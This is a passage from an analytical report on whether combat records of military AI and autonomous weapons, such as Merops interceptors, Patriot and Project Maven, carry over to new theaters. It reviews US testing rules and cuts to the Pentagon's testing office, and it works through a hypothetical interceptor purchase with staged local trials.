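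| Vision-guided drones in Ukraine | Threat, together with weak cameras and software | Fiber-optic control |
| Merops in the Gulf | Unknown; the network needed the most visible work | Additional radars |

The recognition model was clearly the main problem only in Project Maven, where analysts could see its mistakes and developers could retrain it. Elsewhere, a better model would have helped less than a shared radar picture, a cable or a few more minutes of warning. The experiments on satellite images and faces are therefore a limited guide to how weapons will perform. A weapon can fail in a new theater even if its model remains accurate, or succeed with a less accurate model because people and other equipment compensate.

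The human operators' contribution is the hardest to judge. In Somalia, analysts made a weak model useful by discarding its errors, while in Iraq the board wanted crews to have more control over the Patriot system. Both cases support human review, but only by people with enough time and information to disagree with the system. A Patriot crew with no data from other sensors might have approved the same mistaken shots.

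These assignments of cause are rough because several things changed at once in every case, and nobody ran the same test before and after the move. Measuring how much of Maven's error was due to conditions in Somalia, for example, would have required scoring the original model by the same rules on video from both regions. The accounts include an error rate for one region but only an anecdote for the other.

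The selection of cases is also a problem. Maven has long been exempt from public-records requests and its budget is secret, so most of its history comes from interviews. Kraus wonders whether Manson sometimes received a curated view. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified. Merops's kill totals come from people who make, buy or use it. The first public video that Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, believed to show Merops attacking a Shahed-type drone appeared only in June 2026, after thousands of claimed kills. The Ukrainian unit that posted it did not specify which interceptor it had used.

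The cases described here can't show how often performance transfers, because nobody outside the armed forces has a list of all the systems that moved. Investigators examined the Patriot because people died, and Merops came before Congress because of a large purchase. Neither group would have had much reason to write about a detector that worked about as well in its second theater as in its first. Selective reporting can make the success rate look too high or too low. Suppose 40 systems move to new theaters, and 20 keep their performance while 20 lose much of it, for a true success rate of 50%. If sellers publicize 16 successes and only two failures become known, outsiders will see a success rate of 89%. If reporters and investigators uncover 12 failures and sellers reveal only three successes, outsiders will see 20%.

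## What defense testing rules ask of a system already used in combat

No one published results from running the same test before and after any of the moves described so far. Armies have procedures that could require such testing, but officials wrote most of them for new weapons, and the procedures do not easily apply to a weapon already used in another country's war.

### Who checks a weapon before an army buys it

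The manufacturer and the army's program office first check whether the product meets its technical requirements, for example whether an interceptor reaches its promised speed and its seeker locks on at the promised distance. The US Department of Defense (DoD) calls this developmental testing and has a guidebook on it for autonomous systems (DoD, 2025).

Operational testing comes later. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that such tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets specifications. For example, an interceptor could meet every specification and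 still fail because ordinary soldiers take six minutes to launch it. Congress set up an independent Pentagon office to oversee these tests in 1983, partly because the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam.

Lawyers separately check whether international law permits the weapon. Their answer can depend on the test results, because a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians may be unlawful where both are present.

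### Whether an importer can rely on the exporter's legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The duty covers "acquisition or adoption" as well as development, so it also binds states that only buy weapons. Lawyers generally take "new" to mean new to the state acquiring the weapon, even if another army has long used it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews.

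Article 36 does not mention exporters' reviews. On the most sensible reading, a buyer may use the exporter's technical evidence but must reach its own conclusion. The buyer has to apply the law that binds it, which may be stricter than the exporter's. For instance, a state that has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions cannot adopt the conclusions of an exporter that has not.

The facts may differ too. A rifle's lawfulness hardly depends on where soldiers carry it, but a drone that recognizes vehicles by itself has error rates that change with the theater, and those errors put more civilians at risk in some places than others. An exporter could reasonably approve the drone for a front with few civilians, but that approval would not justify using it in a busy port city.

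American export approval doesn't fill this gap. Sales of autonomous weapons go through checks on technology security and foreign disclosure, which protect American secrets but give no assurance that the weapon will work on the buyer's territory.

Australia imports many of its major weapons but carries out its own reviews, a process it described at a 2018 UN meeting on autonomous weapons. Smaller importers may lack the engineers to do the same, and the exporter may classify the evidence they need. These buyers can still approve a weapon for one use, such as attacking drones over the sea, and leave other uses for a later review.

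### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Its testing rules are meant to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed that the previous version had required testing to "ensure" this, and called the new wording a softer requirement (Scharre (2023)). The new wording is also more realistic, since no number of trials can guarantee performance against an enemy who adapts, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

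The directive deals with changed environments in two ways. The stricter one applies to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, mission, intended operating environment, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. A move from Ukraine to the Gulf could change at least three of these. But the text is unclear on whether an identical weapon sent to a new place counts as a "modified version", so officials could argue that it needs no new review.

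Many of the systems most likely to move are exempt from this review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, and supervised autonomous weapons that defend a manned base against urgent or massed attacks by drones, missiles or other equipment. Merops and Patriot batteries probably qualify for one of these exemptions when they defend a base. Project Maven and checkpoint face recognition fall outside the directive because they are not weapons. Whether a system needs review therefore depends on how it is defined, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

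The second, weaker rule has no exemption for base defense. The owner of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must monitor it for changes in design or operating environment that require more testing. Testers must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data, which is the ability Maven's team needed in Somalia. Under this rule, someone should decide whether the Gulf differs enough from Ukraine to require new tests, but the directive doesn't specify how large the difference must be.

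The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gives no credit for combat use. Unless an exemption applies, a weapon that the Pentagon has never reviewed needs approval through a senior review, even if another army has used it for years. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules or its separate requirement for a legal review.

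### The Pentagon's manual on testing AI

DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or DoDM 5000.101, is more detailed. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and covers military systems that contain AI, whether or not they are weapons. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, so it suits detectors like Ukraine's. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cover the language models that developers have added to Maven.

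The manual's main safeguard is an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the data used in development and that the developers never see. This dataset must represent the conditions of use and include examples unlike the training data, to show how the model performs when its environment changes. Testers should also define what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real operating environment. Under these rules, held-back frames from Ukraine would not be enough to test a detector bought for the Gulf, however many there were.

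Testing continues after the system enters service. Program managers must set criteria in advance for when to run new operational tests. Testers must make it possible to detect drift in the incoming data promptly, and support ways to return to an earlier version of the model or a safer mode if the model performs badly. They should also consider whether compressing or converting a model for different hardware affects it, which is likely to be a problem when a company puts existing software on another country's drones.

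To do all this, testers need the model, its training data and details of how the developer trained it. Under the manual, they should seek access through the purchase contract. That could be difficult for a model trained on Ukrainian footage, because British firms cannot download frames from Ukraine's secure platform and so could not give them to a customer's testers. A buyer might need Ukraine's agreement for its testers to work inside the platform, or at least a description of the frames detailed enough to show what is missing from them.

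Under the manual, testers should make the most of "all relevant data", with examples ranging from the contractor's own tests to live-fire trials. Combat results are not among the examples, but the wording doesn't exclude them. A tester could therefore use a system's combat record in Ukraine to decide what to test, or combine it with new results, but nothing in the manual allows that record to replace the independent dataset.

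### The law on operational testing

The U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter is stronger because Congress enacted it, but it covers less. A major weapons program may not go beyond low-rate production until it completes initial operational testing. The director of the test office must approve the test plan in writing before testing starts, and later report on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A copy of the Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* section checked on November 12, 2026 still contains the limit on production.

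The statute does not mention combat use as evidence. It rules out assessments based only on computer modeling, simulation or information in program documents. A record of another army's real engagements is none of these, but it would hardly qualify as an operational test, because the director could not have approved a plan for it in advance. People who work for the contractor may not take part in the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. A similar rule for combat records would have barred Raytheon's staff from helping the Army score the Patriot's results in 1991.

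The statute requires an *initial* test, and a change of theater doesn't trigger another. The Pentagon could send a weapon that passed in a desert to the Arctic ten years later without violating the law. The production rule applies only to major programs, and a purchase of cheap interceptors may be too small to qualify. The Pentagon can also field a major system before the production decision, but the director must then report on it as soon as practicable.

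| Text | Status in late 2026 | If the operating environment changes | Prior combat use as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Current policy as of July 2026 | New senior review for some autonomous weapons; monitoring for all weapons it covers | Not mentioned |
| DoDM 5000.101 | Issued December 2024; less certain | Test data must match the conditions of use; criteria for retesting | Not mentioned, but "all relevant data" could include it |
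| Operational testing statute | In force | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The manual's status is less certain because the Pentagon has rewritten much of its acquisition system since 2024. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the manual's parent instruction, but that entry dates from 2024, so testers may no longer follow the manual.

Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It requires the main parts of the ministry to name senior officers responsible for AI, and it requires teams to manage an AI system's risks throughout its life. This helps when a system moves to a new theater, because there is a named person to ask whether the old evidence still applies. How well it works depends on whether that person receives local test results and has the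 authority to delay a deployment that lacks them.

### Fewer testers and faster purchases

On paper, American rules require a good deal of evidence about the place where a system will be used, but far fewer people are now available to demand it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. In his memo, he projected that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

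The office has since recovered some of its posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists its authorized civilian positions by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
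| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The total in January 2026 was about half what it had been before the order. Land and expeditionary warfare lost the most posts and regained only one. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), critics in Congress start from a higher figure, the 126 authorized civilian posts in GAO's briefing slides.

The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO says several factors contributed to the drop, so the staff cuts don't explain all of it. But according to GAO findings quoted in the letter, the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching soldiers with "undocumented shortfalls". Some of the remaining officers took on programs in areas they did not know well. The order also ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw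 test data, and officers lost access to that data for about two months. Testers need this kind of archive to compare a weapon's results in two places.

Fast-track programs have always had less oversight. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programs in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route for fielding equipment quickly. Test officers told GAO (2026) that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational testing. The officers were describing a possibility rather than a proven practice, but a combat record would give the services a convenient justification for skipping those tests.

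Foreign buyers have also lost a source of evidence. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that congressional leaders were demanding an explanation. The annual reports gave importers assessments of major American weapons by people who were not selling them. Without these reports, a small country has to ask Washington for the findings or rely more on the vendor.

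The Pentagon has been speeding up purchases, especially of drones and defenses against them. It replaced its process for setting military requirements in January 2026 and amended its main acquisition instruction in April. In July Hegseth ordered that a single manager oversee unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In October he issued a directive meant to hasten counter-drone purchases, and a task force spokesperson said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November he issued a corrected copy of recent guidance meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

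In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository could be the most useful part for judging transfer, because failures in a second theater are what public records most often lack. The bill would also make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic environments. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

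### Trials in Ukraine and on an American range

Companies can also obtain a combat record without selling anything first. In July 2025 Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defense technology organization, launched Test in Ukraine, a scheme in which foreign firms send their products and train Ukrainian users online. Ukrainian forces then try the products and send back reports.

The scheme has an advantage over a company's own demonstration, because the users did not build the product and have good reason to reject one that wastes their time. But the reports go to the company, which can advertise only the good ones. A buyer should ask to see every report on the product, and ask Brave1 to confirm that none is missing. Even a complete set would come from one war. Its conditions may be close to those a European army preparing for a Russian attack expects, but for a navy in the Pacific it is mainly a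 hard test of jamming resistance and ease of use.

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, by contrast, held its first trials in early 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia, where American military operators flew small attack drones from competing companies. Some of the designs had a combat record in Ukraine. Having the same operators fly competing drones on the same range lets everyone count the failures and removes one of the largest uncertainties in a combat record, the skill of the original pilots.

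A good score there would show that a design can succeed with American users and away from its original radio environment. It would not separate the effect of the record from that of the design, since a company with experience in Ukraine may also have better engineers or more money. The range in Georgia has forest and humid heat, but a scheduled competition has no enemy who studies the drones for a month and then changes frequency. If an army used both Ukraine's reports and the range scores, it would learn most from a drone that did well in one and badly in the other, because some difference between the two settings must explain the result.

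### How much testing a combat-proven system needs

Supporters of faster purchasing argue that slow testing costs lives. The Iranian drone attack on Port Shuaiba in Kuwait is a strong example, because Merops was already in use in Ukraine but had not yet reached the Gulf. Nobody can know whether it would have stopped that drone, but a base with some chance of interception is better off than one with no interceptors, and test reports rarely include the harm caused by such delays. Supporters can also say that years of war against a capable opponent are a harder test than any a test office could stage.

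The case for local testing is that combat tests a system only under the conditions of that war. Another year of successful interceptions over Kyiv would not have revealed that warning times are shorter in the Gulf, or that some products there would not work together. Former senior officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that Hegseth's cuts could speed up fielding but might remove independent oversight.

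The two sides disagree less about existing procedures than it seems. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon's test policies needed updating to support faster delivery. According to the letter from Congress, its 13 recommendations favor involving testers early and testing in rapid rounds, and the department had addressed none of them by August 2026. Slow testing is a problem, but cutting the number of testers doesn't obviously speed up the remaining tests.

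How much to test depends mainly on what happens if the combat record is misleading. A calculation shows why sending a system is a different decision from relying on it. Suppose 100 drones attack a base whose existing defenses stop 90% of the drones that reach them. The army adds an outer layer of interceptors, which might stop 80% of the drones, as their record suggests, or only 30%. The table shows how many drones get through.

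| Decision | Interceptors stop 80% | Interceptors stop 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No interceptors | 10 | 10 |
| Add interceptors, keep existing defenses | 2 | 7 |
| Add interceptors, move some existing defenses away, so the rest stop only 70% | 6 | 21 |

Adding the interceptors helps even if most of their record fails to transfer, and waiting for a trial would let more drones through, so the army should send them at once. Moving other defenses away is reasonable if the record holds, but more than doubles the losses if it doesn't. That decision should wait for local results, and it usually can, because the trial can take place while the interceptors are on duty.

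The table leaves out any harm the interceptors themselves cause. If they fly into a friendly helicopter, or fill the operators' screens with false tracks during an attack, the second row may be worse than the first. In 2003, Patriots stopped the ballistic missiles they engaged, but they also hit friendly aircraft and killed three allied aircrew.

The case for speed is much weaker for a drone that selects and attacks vehicles by itself. An army should test such a drone before first use, because a later software update cannot undo the mistaken killing of a civilian and the army normally has other weapons in the meantime. Software that points out vehicles to an analyst can go into use almost immediately, provided that a person checks its output against other evidence and nobody assumes an area is clear because the software found nothing there.

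Concerns about slow testing apply less to small interceptors than to fighter aircraft. An operational test of a new fighter takes years, but a few dozen launches of a small interceptor take days. Crews can also do part of a trial as they unpack equipment and connect radars.

### A worked purchase

In a hypothetical case, a Gulf state wants 2,000 interceptor drones to protect a coastal desalination plant. The seller cites a 90% success rate against Shahed drones in Ukraine. The state is not under attack but expects to be within months.

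The buyer asks the seller for the full list of attempts, including failures, for the software version on sale. It also asks for a description of the training data, the technical documents needed to connect other radars, and access to the model for its own testers. It asks the exporting government for the technical evidence behind the legal review, so that its own lawyers can review the interceptor for use against drones over the plant and the sea. If the seller refuses to supply the failures, the buyer treats the 90% figure as a marketing claim and plans a larger trial.

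**What the record lacks.** The seller provides 700 launches with the current version. The buyer compares them with the conditions at the plant:

| Condition at the plant | Launches in the record | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shahed on a clear night | 260 | Mostly accept the record |
| Jet-powered drone with short warning | 14 | Live launches |
| Midday heat above 45°C | 0 | Live launches |
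| Haze over open sea | 0 | Live launches |
| The buyer's own radar | 0 | Connect it before launching anything |
| Many civilian aircraft nearby | 0 | Run the system without permission to launch |

The 260 launches on clear nights remain valuable, because they let the buyer spend its trial on conditions that the record does not cover.

In the local trial, the state starts by ordering 200 interceptors, with an option on the other 1,800. Engineers first connect the radar to the control station, because this uses no interceptors and a failure here would make every later step pointless.

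Next, local crews run the system beside the plant for two weeks without permission to launch and record every aircraft it would have proposed attacking. If 3,000 harmless flights pass without a wrong proposal, the error rate is probably below 0.1%. That is good but not sufficient for automatic launches, because with 200 civilian flights a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean a wrong proposal every five days.

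The crews then make 36 live launches at target drones, 12 each against fast drones, in midday heat and in sea haze, spread over several days to keep the trials as independent as possible. The buyer decides beforehand that the interceptor must succeed at least 10 times out of 12 in each condition. If its true success rate in one condition had fallen to 50%, it would pass there only about 2% of the time. If the rate were still 90% in every condition, it would pass any one of them 89% of the time, but all three only 70% of the time. So if the interceptor narrowly fails in a single condition, the buyer orders another 12 launches in that condition instead of canceling the purchase. The results are scored by officers who will not be promoted for a successful purchase, and the seller's staff only watch.

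Suppose the interceptor passes in heat and against fast drones but succeeds in only 6 of 12 launches in sea haze. The buyer can still use it initially, with limits. The buyer keeps the plant's older defenses and does not count on the interceptor in haze. A person approves every launch, and the buyer allows launches only over the sea and away from the nearest airport's approach path. The buyer also writes down what would lift each limit. For haze, that might be a retrained seeker that passes a new set of 12 launches.

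The seller needs local recordings to retrain the seeker. The buyer gives the seller recordings from some days and keeps those from other days for its own tests. If the buyer handed over everything, the next version could score well on the trial data without having improved in haze generally.

Once the interceptors are in service, crews log every order to launch, and an officer reviews the results after every ten launches. Four or more failures in a group of ten lead to an investigation and new tests. A system that still succeeds 90% of the time would be investigated after about 1% of these groups, while one that had dropped to 50% would be investigated after 83%. Because some months may have no launches, crews also fly practice drones at regular intervals.

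Some changes, such as a software update, a replacement radar, or the first season of dust storms, call for new tests before any failures occur. The buyer also keeps the previous software version ready to reinstall. If intelligence reports that Iranian drones have begun to maneuver in the last seconds of flight, crews should test against maneuvering drones that week, because the next ten real launches might all come in one night.
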